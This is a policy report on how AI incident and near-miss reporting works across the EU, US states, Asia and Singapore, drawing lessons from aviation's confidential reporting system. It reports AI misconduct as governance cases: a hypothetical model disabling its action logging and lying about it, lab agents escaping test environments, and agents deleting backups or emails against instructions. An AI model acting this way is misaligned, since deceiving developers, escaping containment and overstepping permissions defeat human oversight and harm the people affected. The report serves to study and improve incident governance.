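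The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require harm, but the law does require that the deception occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. For example, a model doing routine programming inside its developer's offices might switch off the software recording its actions and then report that the recording was working. If an engineer noticed within minutes and stopped it, that would be a near miss in the ordinary sense, and the developer might well have to report it.

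Existing reporting requirements make the gap narrower than Wong's speech suggests, but not in the area he was discussing. The developer is best placed to detect a model that deceives it, often before any customer has used the model. The developer also judges whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions. A model that misled a customer about which files it had deleted would not trigger a report.

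It is doubtful that the trigger in California's law covers even the July intrusions. OpenAI's agents defeated a control when they got out of a test environment, but exploiting a software weakness is not obviously deception. The exception for tests might not help OpenAI, because it designed its test to measure hacking, not escape. Claude deceived nobody, because it believed it was in a simulation. The law therefore gave Anthropic no clear duty to report, and OpenAI at most an arguable one.

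SB 53 places no duty on user organisations. The Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a business could use that channel. However, the office may choose whether to review these reports. The state may pass reports to the federal government and to its own legislature, governor and agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments, but they should at least be able to read the anonymised summaries that the office must produce each year from January 2027.

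New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will require faster reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 moved its start to 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The amendments also brought the definitions close to California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more near misses, including cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

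### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the operators of systems trained with the most computing power to assess risks throughout a system's life, maintain a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry could learn about near misses from these submissions, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular event. The Act is aimed at businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so an office that only uses an AI tool would have nothing to submit.

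Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, does not require companies to report incidents. It allows the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and to advise companies. Businesses are supposed to cooperate, but the Act has no penalties. If Japan joined the pilot, it would have few existing AI reports to contribute, but also no competing reporting system to reconcile with the new one.

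China requires the fastest reports, under rules that are not specific to AI. Since November 2025, network operators, a term broad enough to include most organisations with computer systems, have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a set severity. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and most others within four. The rules cover software defects and failures as well as attacks, so a malfunctioning AI agent could trigger them. But the severity levels depend on damage. One of the lower limits is a direct loss of 5 million yuan, which an averted disaster would not reach.

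China also has a narrow reporting duty that applies even when no one is injured. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop its model from producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The duty is meant to control content. Much of what is illegal to publish in China would not count as a safety failure elsewhere, so these reports would be hard to combine with those from other countries.

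### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The July intrusions have become the first test of the AI Act's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, on 14 October, that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

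In Dublin that day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. Five days earlier she had told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

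The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. By early December it had the replies but had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

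Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. If that exclusion covers the intrusions, the developers had no duty to report them under Article 55. Europe's reporting rules would then not cover the year's most important AI incidents, regardless of how much harm they did.

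The exclusion concerns models that are not yet on the market, but only one of the models in OpenAI's test was unreleased. OpenAI has a better argument that the exclusion covers that model. For the others, it would have to argue that testing a product already on sale still counts as testing before release, which is a strained reading.

The Act also says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, even though the agents reached real organisations, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, in which a provider gathers data on how a system performs. OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to keep their models in closed environments, so it would be odd to call an escape a planned trial.

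According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. Including "development" would add little if the law covered only what happens after release. A company could reply that the word refers to the continued development of models already on sale. The Commission's case therefore looks reasonable for released models but uncertain for the unreleased one, and a court may eventually have to decide.

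Even a decision in the Commission's favour would do little for users, who encounter failures in everyday use and not in developers' tests. The decision does matter for the design of Wong's pilot. If the lawyers are right, participants could not count on the EU's mandatory system for reports of accidents in testing, so those who wanted such reports would have to ask for them.

### Singapore's own rules

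Singapore has no general law that requires anyone to report AI incidents. It has relied mostly on voluntary guidance, including a governance framework for AI agents that it published in January 2026. An AI failure there is reportable only if it meets the conditions of a law on cybersecurity, personal data or a particular industry.

The Cybersecurity Act applies mainly to the owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity, water and healthcare. They must report certain incidents to the Commissioner of Cybersecurity within two hours. An incident need not cause damage, since jeopardising a computer's security can be enough, but it must involve an act carried out "without lawful authority". If another company's AI agent broke into a hospital's critical systems, the hospital would have to report it, even if staff stopped the agent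 before it accessed any patient records. If the hospital's own agent made a dangerous mistake while using access it had been given, the Act would probably not apply.

Singapore's data protection law requires companies to report a data breach if it is likely to cause significant harm to people or affects at least 500 of them. The law does not cover public agencies, which follow the government's internal rules. Banks have a broader duty. They must tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, within an hour of discovering a system malfunction that severely disrupts their operations or materially affects their customers. This duty would cover an AI system that froze thousands of accounts by mistake, even if no attacker was involved, but not one that an employee stopped just before it froze them.

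The government was reconsidering its approach shortly before Wong made his proposal. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that Teo was looking at stronger measures as AI systems became more autonomous. The next day, Tan told parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Neither minister is known to have proposed a duty to report incidents, but such a review would be an obvious place to propose one.

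CNA also said there had been no reported cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent against Singapore's government agencies. That statement does not cover mistakes by agents that the agencies run themselves, which are closer to what Wong described three weeks later.

At a closed-door meeting during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore in October, countries also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report cyberattacks and breaches by AI systems faster, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. The Cybersecurity Act already covers, in part, the reporting of attacks by their victims. The requests did not include harmful mistakes by authorised AI agents, which Singapore's laws also largely leave out.

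### The deleted backups under each rule

The invented agency, whose AI agent deleted some of its backups before a clerk cut off access, would have no duty to report under any of the AI laws. In the EU, Article 73 would not apply because tidying up files is not a high-risk use. Even if it were, the deletion would not meet the definition of a serious incident, since most of the backups survived and the live records were intact. For the same reasons, the model's developer would have nothing to report under Article 55, even if it heard about the event. The deletion would not fall under the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches either, because the agent had permission to delete files.

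California's law would not apply because nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. The same would be true of New York's law from January. In South Korea, the system's operator might mention the event when submitting its risk management results, but only if the agency had told the operator about it. Japan does not require reporting. In China, the agency would count as a network operator, but the loss of a few spare copies would be far below the threshold for reporting. In Singapore, the Cybersecurity Act would probably not cover the event because of the agent's permissions, and the data protection law does not bind public agencies. Internal government rules might still require the clerk's manager to report it.

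It is less clear whether the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires AI incidents to be reported. It covers central government bodies and many organisations in important sectors, and it defines an incident as any event that compromises stored data or the services that depend on them. The event doesn't have to involve an attacker, so an AI agent deleting backups by mistake could count. Organisations must report significant incidents, including those merely "capable of causing" severe disruption to their services, and must send an early warning within 24 hours.

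Whether the agency had to report would depend on how close it had come to disaster. A lawyer could argue that it did, because one disk failure would have destroyed years of public records, or that it didn't, because the live system kept working and the agency could make new backups by the evening. Even without a duty to report, the agency could do so voluntarily, because NIS2 defines near misses and lets organisations notify national cybersecurity teams about them. Wong's claim is therefore weaker for cybersecurity law than for AI law, at least in Europe. But the cybersecurity team might record the event only as a loss of backups, without naming the model.

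If the clerk had been at lunch and the records had been lost for good, only some of the results would change. The EU agency would almost certainly have to report under NIS2, and under data protection law if the files contained personal information. The model's developer might have to report serious harm to property under Article 55, if lost data counts as property and someone told the developer about it. In China, the duty would depend on the size of the loss. Article 73 would still not apply, and neither would the laws in California and New York. In Singapore, none of the laws described here would require the agency to tell anyone, even if it had lost its entire archive to its own AI agent.

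## What does aviation's experience with incident reporting show?

American aviation once had a gap much like the one Wong described. Until 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator, had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report a dangerous flight procedure near an airport. It created one after a crash that killed 92 people. The system has since received more than two million reports, which have led to many repairs and some rule changes. Nobody knows how many accidents the reports have prevented, and hospitals that adopted the idea have benefited much less from it.

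### Investigation, safety management and voluntary reporting

Wong's comparison with aviation covers several arrangements that work differently. The international arrangements are based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Annex 13 to the convention governs the investigation of accidents and serious incidents. Investigators look for causes to prevent similar ones, and leave blame to the courts. From 23 November 2028, an amendment will entitle investigators to immediate and unrestricted access to all evidence, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*. ICAO says that a country may hand an investigation to another state or invite outsiders to observe, which should help when others doubt the country's impartiality.

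Annex 19 covers routine safety management, before any accident occurs. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) sets out a revised version, which has applied since 26 November 2026. Governments must collect and analyse safety data, and each must run a voluntary reporting system for events that its mandatory systems miss. They may not release voluntary reports to the public or use them to discipline, sue or prosecute anyone, unless an exception applies. One exception covers signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime. Another allows release if an authority decides that justice requires it and that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future reporting.

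A government that finds a danger of interest to other countries must tell them as soon as possible, once they have agreed on how to protect the information. Each of these standards binds a government unless it notifies ICAO of a difference. Pilots can therefore choose whether to file a voluntary report, but governments must provide somewhere to send it and tell other countries about dangers that concern them. Wong's proposed pilot program for AI incidents would let governments decide whether to do either.

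National reporting systems came long before the international duty in Annex 19, which dates from 2013. The United States started its confidential system in 1976, followed by Britain in 1982 and Singapore in 2004. Wong's pilot would try to build the exchange between countries before most of them have national systems for collecting reports.

Aviation also uses "incident" for events that fall short of an accident, so many aviation incidents are what Wong would call near misses.

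### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, reconstructed what followed in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). A controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was still 44 miles from the airport. The captain took this to mean that the crew could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. During the descent, the captain noticed that the chart also gave a minimum of 3,400 feet, but concluded that it did not apply to their route. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia at an elevation of about 1,670 feet, some 25 nautical miles short of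 Dulles, killing everyone on board.

The crew believed that a controller would not clear them for the approach until they were past all obstructions, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on their chart. The NTSB named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and traced that decision to unclear procedures in air traffic control.

The investigators also learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew was from United, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). They descended to 1,800 feet too early, missed the mountain, and recognised the error only when they went over the approach after landing. They told the company because it had begun a programme that January for pilots to report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. United investigated and sent a notice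 to all its crews, but TWA's pilots did not receive it. The notice reminded crews that "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own, and told them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a system for passing such a warning from one airline to the rest. But according to the NTSB, United did contact FAA staff at the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future issue the clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, all of whom read it correctly, so it saw no need to recommend changes to the FAA.

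The US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that "cleared for the approach" could mislead pilots into descending too early. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on this confusion, which it had known about for several years, as a contributing factor in the crash.

The case supports Wong's argument that a lesson should not stay within one company, because United's notice might well have saved the TWA crew. But in the same case, a regulator received warnings and did too little with them. If Singapore's proposed pilot program only moved reports between governments, it could fail in the same way.

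### Why NASA runs the American system

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that people did not report unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses recommended a system that would give immunity to anyone who reported a hazard. In May 1975, six months before the NTSB adopted its report, the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme without penalties.

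The FAA could not easily run the reporting programme itself, because it also enforces the rules against pilots. It recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting and using the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. So the FAA turned to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which had no power to punish anyone. Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the system and grants the protection from penalties, while NASA sets its policy and handles the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

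### How a report becomes a warning

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, online or on paper, about an unsafe event or just a hazard they have noticed. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Private pilots and others in general aviation sent 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

Filing brings limited protection, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

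- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The waiver covers only unintentional mistakes that ended harmlessly, which are also the events an authority is least likely to learn about in any other way. A pilot who deliberately skipped a safety check does not qualify, and neither does one who crashed.

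Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They sort it into a broad category, decide how urgently to handle it, and combine it with any other reports of the same event. They then choose some reports for closer study and coding, and an analyst may phone the person who filed a report to clarify a point. If the clerk who stopped the AI agent from deleting backups had reported to such a system, an analyst could have phoned to ask whether anyone had told the agent which copies to keep, a detail that a form might not have had a box for.

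NASA can make these calls only because it initially knows who sent each report, so the system is confidential but not anonymous. Staff later remove all identifying details and return the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address. The reporter keeps this strip as proof of filing if the FAA opens a case. NASA then destroys the original report. By 1996, NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without violating any reporter's confidentiality.

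NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. When a report points to one, staff send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it, and they raise some alerts in a monthly call with the FAA and others. NASA gives examples from 2023. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport's representative promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it nearer the runway. After another alert, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction.

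Fully analyzed reports enter a public database with their identifying details removed. Researchers, airlines and journalists can search it. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter, where thousands of other crews can read about one crew's mistake.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million since 1976. NASA has issued a little over 8,150 alerts in that time, including 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports received that month. Wong's pilot might get more from each report if participants sent only serious cases, but someone with relevant expertise would still have to read a great many to find the few that call for a warning.

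### The evidence that reporting prevents accidents

The best evidence consists of particular hazards that people reported and others then removed. NASA also credits the system with contributing to broader changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. In 1996 NASA wrote that the system had saved lives "without any doubt". Thirty years later NASA called the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Both statements can be true. It would be surprising if none of the thousands of corrections to charts, markings and faulty parts had averted a crash, but nobody can say which ones did.

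The type of accident that destroyed Flight 514 shows why a total can't be calculated. After the crash, the FAA gave airlines until December 1975 to fit a device that warns crews when the ground is too close. It also changed what controllers must tell pilots about altitude, rewrote the rule on pilots' responsibilities, and added an altitude alert to controllers' radar. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground later fell from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. The FAA gives much of the credit to the warning device and its successor. ASRS opened four months after the deadline for fitting the first version, so its share of the improvement can't be separated from that of the other changes.

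Voluntary reports also cannot show how often something happens, because the number of reports depends on both how many events occur and what share of them people report, and that share is unknown. A hundred reports could come from 200 events with half of them reported, or from 10,000 events with 1% of them reported. If the number of reports rises to 150 the next year, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report.

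People who run aviation reporting systems regularly have to work out what a change in the number of reports means. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects reports from charter operators and other members, received 210 in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that the season, safer flying or weaker participation might explain the fall. NASA took a surge in reports in 2023 as a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Either reading may be correct, but because a rise or a fall can be good news, the number of reports does not measure safety, and governments in an AI pilot would be unwise to set targets for it.

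### What happened when hospitals copied the idea

Hospitals are the nearest thing to a test of whether aviation's method works elsewhere. Around 2000, influential reports in the United States and Britain urged health services to learn from their mistakes as airlines did. Many then set up systems for staff to report mishaps so that others could study them. England's national system opened in 2003. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, it had gathered over four million reports when ASRS, founded 27 years earlier, held roughly 1.25 million.

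By that measure England had overtaken aviation, but the same article cites studies over several years that found a lack of evidence that care had become safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* reports that reviews of existing systems consistently found little evidence that the systems had improved patient safety or led hospitals to learn more from mistakes. One reason was doctors' reluctance to take part, which *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons and surgical trainees, describes as a critical limit on the quality of the reports.

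Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that hospitals had copied aviation's forms and databases but left out most of the work that follows a report. Unlike hospitals, airlines had investigated accidents for decades before they began collecting incident reports, so they already had people who knew how to find a cause and get it fixed.

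Macrae compares the result to the 47 filing cabinets British Airways had in 1989, full of old investigations that it lacked the staff to search for patterns. Health services built the electronic equivalent and then praised themselves for collecting so many reports. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English figures Macrae cites, although hospitals could have counted common falls better by other means. Macrae points out that if the same kind of event keeps turning up, the organisation is poor at learning from reports, even though its staff are good at making them.

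The systems also caught only a tiny fraction of the harm, and many gave staff very little response. Hospital staff often had to report to their own managers, who might filter out bad news or use it to punish someone. At airlines, reports usually go to an independent safety team that answers to the board. Macrae sees a report as only a prompt to investigate, so it can be short, biased and partly wrong and still be useful if someone then finds out what happened. *Incident reporting and patient safety* similarly argues that a thorough analysis of a few incidents is probably worth more than a quick look at many.

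Twenty agencies could each file a neatly classified report about an agent like the one that deleted backups, without anyone discovering why the model treats backups as unneeded files. One agency that worked with the developer to reproduce the fault might do more good. And if the clerk had to report through the manager who bought the agent, people outside the office might never learn of the event.

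A lack of evidence that reporting made hospital care safer does not prove that it had no effect. Researchers have the same difficulty measuring the effect in hospitals that NASA has in aviation, and Macrae acknowledges some strong examples of improvement after serious incidents. Still, ASRS has a steady record of specific corrections, while hospital systems have much less to show for far more reports.

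The proposed solution is also unproven. In 2017 England became the first country to set up an independent body to investigate safety risks across its health system, modelled on those in aviation and other transport industries. Macrae and Stewart (2019) recommend this approach in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, but both had worked for the new body. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that a member of the body's advisory panel conceded that the benefit to safety was untested.

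Macrae and Stewart also warn that healthcare is better understood as perhaps 20 different industries, so a method that suits surgery may not suit mental health care. Organisations that use AI are more varied still. A bank, a school and a water company may run the same model for very different purposes, and an analyst who understands one may not understand the others.

### Where AI differs from aviation

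**AI agents have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder.** An airliner records its altitude, speed and cockpit conversation in a standard form, and the NTSB used that record to establish what the crew of Flight 514 thought they were doing. An AI agent's logs vary with the product and the customer's settings, and the developer and the organisation using the agent may each hold only part of them.

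The gap is smaller than it sounds, because software is easy to record. Hugging Face and Anthropic each reconstructed what AI agents had done from stored records. But there is no agreement on what to keep, for how long, or who may read it. ASRS depends mainly on what people remember and write down, so a useful scheme could start without full logs. Even so, anyone investigating an AI failure will need logs more than NASA's analysts do, because a pilot can usually explain a mistake afterwards, while an AI model's explanation may have little to do with what caused its behaviour.

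Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a warning about a faulty part stays useful for years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so customers may have moved on to the next version by the time a government has received, translated and circulated a report.

Many lessons still apply after a model is replaced, however. Flight 514 crashed because of a misunderstood phrase and a confusing chart, not because of anything peculiar to the Boeing 727. Anthropic's incidents likewise began with a misunderstanding between two companies about internet access. An agency that lets an AI agent delete its only backups has a problem whichever model it uses. Reports of faults in the model itself need to include the exact version and be shared quickly. NASA's five-day limit for a first screening would be a reasonable standard to copy. Developers can also correct a fault for every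 customer at once, which no aircraft manufacturer can do with a faulty part.

**Commercial secrecy.** Developers compete on how their models work, so they have reason to keep the details private. Organisations that use AI may not want customers to know that a system nearly lost their records. Since only a few companies build frontier models, even a vague report could reveal whose product failed.

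Airlines compete too, and United promised its pilots that it would not voluntarily give outsiders information that could identify them. Aviation has dealt with this by keeping people anonymous while naming the aircraft. One of the alerts that NASA listed in 1996 named a Boeing 747-100 as the aircraft with a failed autopilot gyroscope, even though very few companies make large airliners. An AI scheme could similarly name the model and withhold the agency's name. This would not settle how much a developer must reveal about the cause. Under the amended Annex 13, accident investigators will have a right to all the evidence, whereas the outside researchers who agreed to examine OpenAI's models depend on what the company lets them see.

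The most serious difference is that AI has no licensing authority with powers like those of aviation regulators. ICAO requires governments to check that people and organisations meet set standards before they fly, repair or build aircraft, to give inspectors access to their premises and records, and to enforce the rules. The reporting system relies on these powers both to encourage reports and to act on them. The FAA can offer pilots relief from penalties because it is the body that would impose them, and it can turn a warning into an order for every airline in the country.

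No authority has that combination of powers over AI. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it can fine developers, but most organisations that use AI need no licence to run a model, so they have none to lose. A regulator's waiver would mean little to the clerk's agency, which has more to fear from an angry minister or a newspaper. For such organisations, confidentiality would have to provide most of the encouragement to report that immunity gives pilots.

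ASRS has no power to order repairs either, and many of its alerts succeed because an airport or airline would rather fix a hazard than leave it. Organisations that use AI could also act on a warning without anyone's permission, for instance by removing an agent's right to delete files. Legal powers do not guarantee action. The FAA had ample authority before December 1974 but did not change the confusing phrase. But once it decided to act, it required airlines to fit the warning device within a year. The governments in Wong's pilot could not impose a comparable change on every frontier model.

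## How could countries agree on categories and a common report?

The first step of Wong's pilot, agreeing on incident categories and what information to share, does not require the powers that aviation regulators have. Much of the groundwork already exists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions and a reporting form, and public databases hold thousands of classified events. But most of this work describes harm reported in the news and is poorly suited to near misses inside organisations.

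### One event, several categories

Officials could sort an AI failure by its cause, the type of system, the harm it did or how close it came to doing harm. In the invented case of the deleted backups, the cause might be a vague instruction, a misjudgement by the model or an agency that gave its agent too much access. The system is both an AI agent and office software. The harm is a few lost copies, or negligible, but one disk failure would have meant losing public records. A developer would care most about the cause. Another agency deciding what its own agent may delete would look for events involving agents.

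*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main classification schemes. One, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts events by harm. Its scheme separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may still happen. Researchers at MIT have one scheme for causes and another that divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

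Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose between these schemes, because they serve different purposes and a database can use several at once. Differences in definitions are harder to leave unresolved, because definitions determine who must report what. If that is right, participants in the pilot could spend less time on categories than Wong's order of work suggests. Each country could sort a detailed report in its own way if they all agreed on which events to report.

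Categories also go out of date. A scheme designed before the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most events under "other". Newer categories can be too broad. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, and put 11 of them in one group covering agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one of these, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. Another involved AI-driven ransomware. The email case closely resembles the deleted backups, but the ransomware was a crime and calls for a different response.

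Participants would also need a rule for counting incidents. If the same model deleted backups at 12 agencies, one country might record one incident and another might record 12. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open questions.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) offers a set of graded terms. An AI incident can be a single event or a series of them, and the AI system may lead to the harm directly or indirectly. The harm must be one of these:

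- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

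The OECD has no separate term for near misses and counts them as hazards, a much broader category. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds and labels news reports automatically. Of the 17 newest entries in early December 2026, 11 were labelled hazards, but none of those described an event that someone had stopped just in time. The 11 included a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and a fall in the price of Bitcoin.

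One of the other six entries described a near miss. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The monitor labelled this an incident because AI had played a direct part in the attempt, though it also recorded that the man lost nothing. "Hazard" looks like the better label under the OECD's own definitions. Seventeen entries are a small sample, but a government that searched the monitor's hazards for near misses would probably find mostly warnings about the future.

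Other definitions count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET proposal for mandatory reporting, also includes near misses. The same near miss could therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition, an incident in the database and not reportable under the EU's AI Act.

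Countries would also need to distinguish failures of AI from other problems in the AI industry. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had listed smog from gas turbines at a data centre run by the AI developer xAI. The smog may well have harmed people, but no AI system produced it.

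The pilot could give near misses their own category, limited to events that actually happened, which would exclude speeches and share prices. Officials could still disagree about some cases. The agent in the invented example destroyed some backups, and an official could reasonably call that harm to property, which would make it an incident. Such disagreements would matter less if participants used the same form for incidents and near misses, because the others would receive the report under either label.

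### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has already designed a common reporting form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) chose 29 items from 88 candidates in four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 added information the ten did not cover. No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

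Only seven items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The choices for severity run from hazard to disaster, so an organisation can use the form for a near miss. It can tick several options to explain the link, such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act or human error. The agency with the deleted backups might tick both direct cause and human error, because the OECD's examples of human error include configuring a system wrongly and monitoring it poorly.

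The optional items are more surprising. They include the date, the country, and the name and version of the AI system, so a report could meet the minimum without any of them. Leaving them optional makes sense for a form open to the public, since a person harmed by an AI system may not know which one it was. The OECD expressly allows others to make more items mandatory, and the pilot's participants would have good reason to do so because they would be governments and organisations with technical staff.

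In other respects the form suits Wong's purpose. Perset and colleagues intended it to complement national rules, and argued that countries should align their reporting before they build separate systems, because aligning them later would be costly. An official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority contributed to the work. The OECD also encouraged national authorities to test the form, which the pilot could do. The OECD planned to try the form too, by accepting reports from the public, but its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described that process as still in development.

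Reporting forms differ mainly in how much information they require at the start. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's form with CSET's proposal and a European Commission template. The Commission wants a product's exact software version and separate dates for when an incident began, ended and was discovered, but leaves the definitive cause to a final report. CSET wants detailed technical documents, including the developer's descriptions of the model. The OECD focuses more on how an organisation was using the system, including how much the system could do on its own.

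Sidhu and colleagues trace these differences to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. A form meant to establish causes has to be longer than one meant to flag events for investigation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. The others are who sends and receives reports, what types of event they cover, how far the risk must have materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

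Wong's stated goal was to help others prevent a repeat. Knowing what the agent had permission to delete is more useful for that than a precise estimate of the damage, particularly when there was almost none.

The pilot also needs a way to decide which events are serious enough to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies eight criteria to ten documented incidents, and to altered versions of those incidents, to find where classification fails. The exercise revealed recurring design flaws that cause current frameworks to miss incidents. Participants in the pilot could test their own draft criteria the same way before adopting them, using cases such as the July intrusions and a few routine office mishaps.

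### What the public databases hold and miss

The OECD's monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Earlier that year, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 14,530 there, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The same paper counted 1,460 incidents in the far smaller AI Incident Database, whose numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

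The gap is weak evidence of how many AI failures occur, because the two collections work differently. The OECD uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and it uses language models to select the events that qualify. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to create a separate entry. Duplicates can also appear sooner, as with the OECD monitor's two entries on Bitcoin's fall below $50,000, both dated 4 December.

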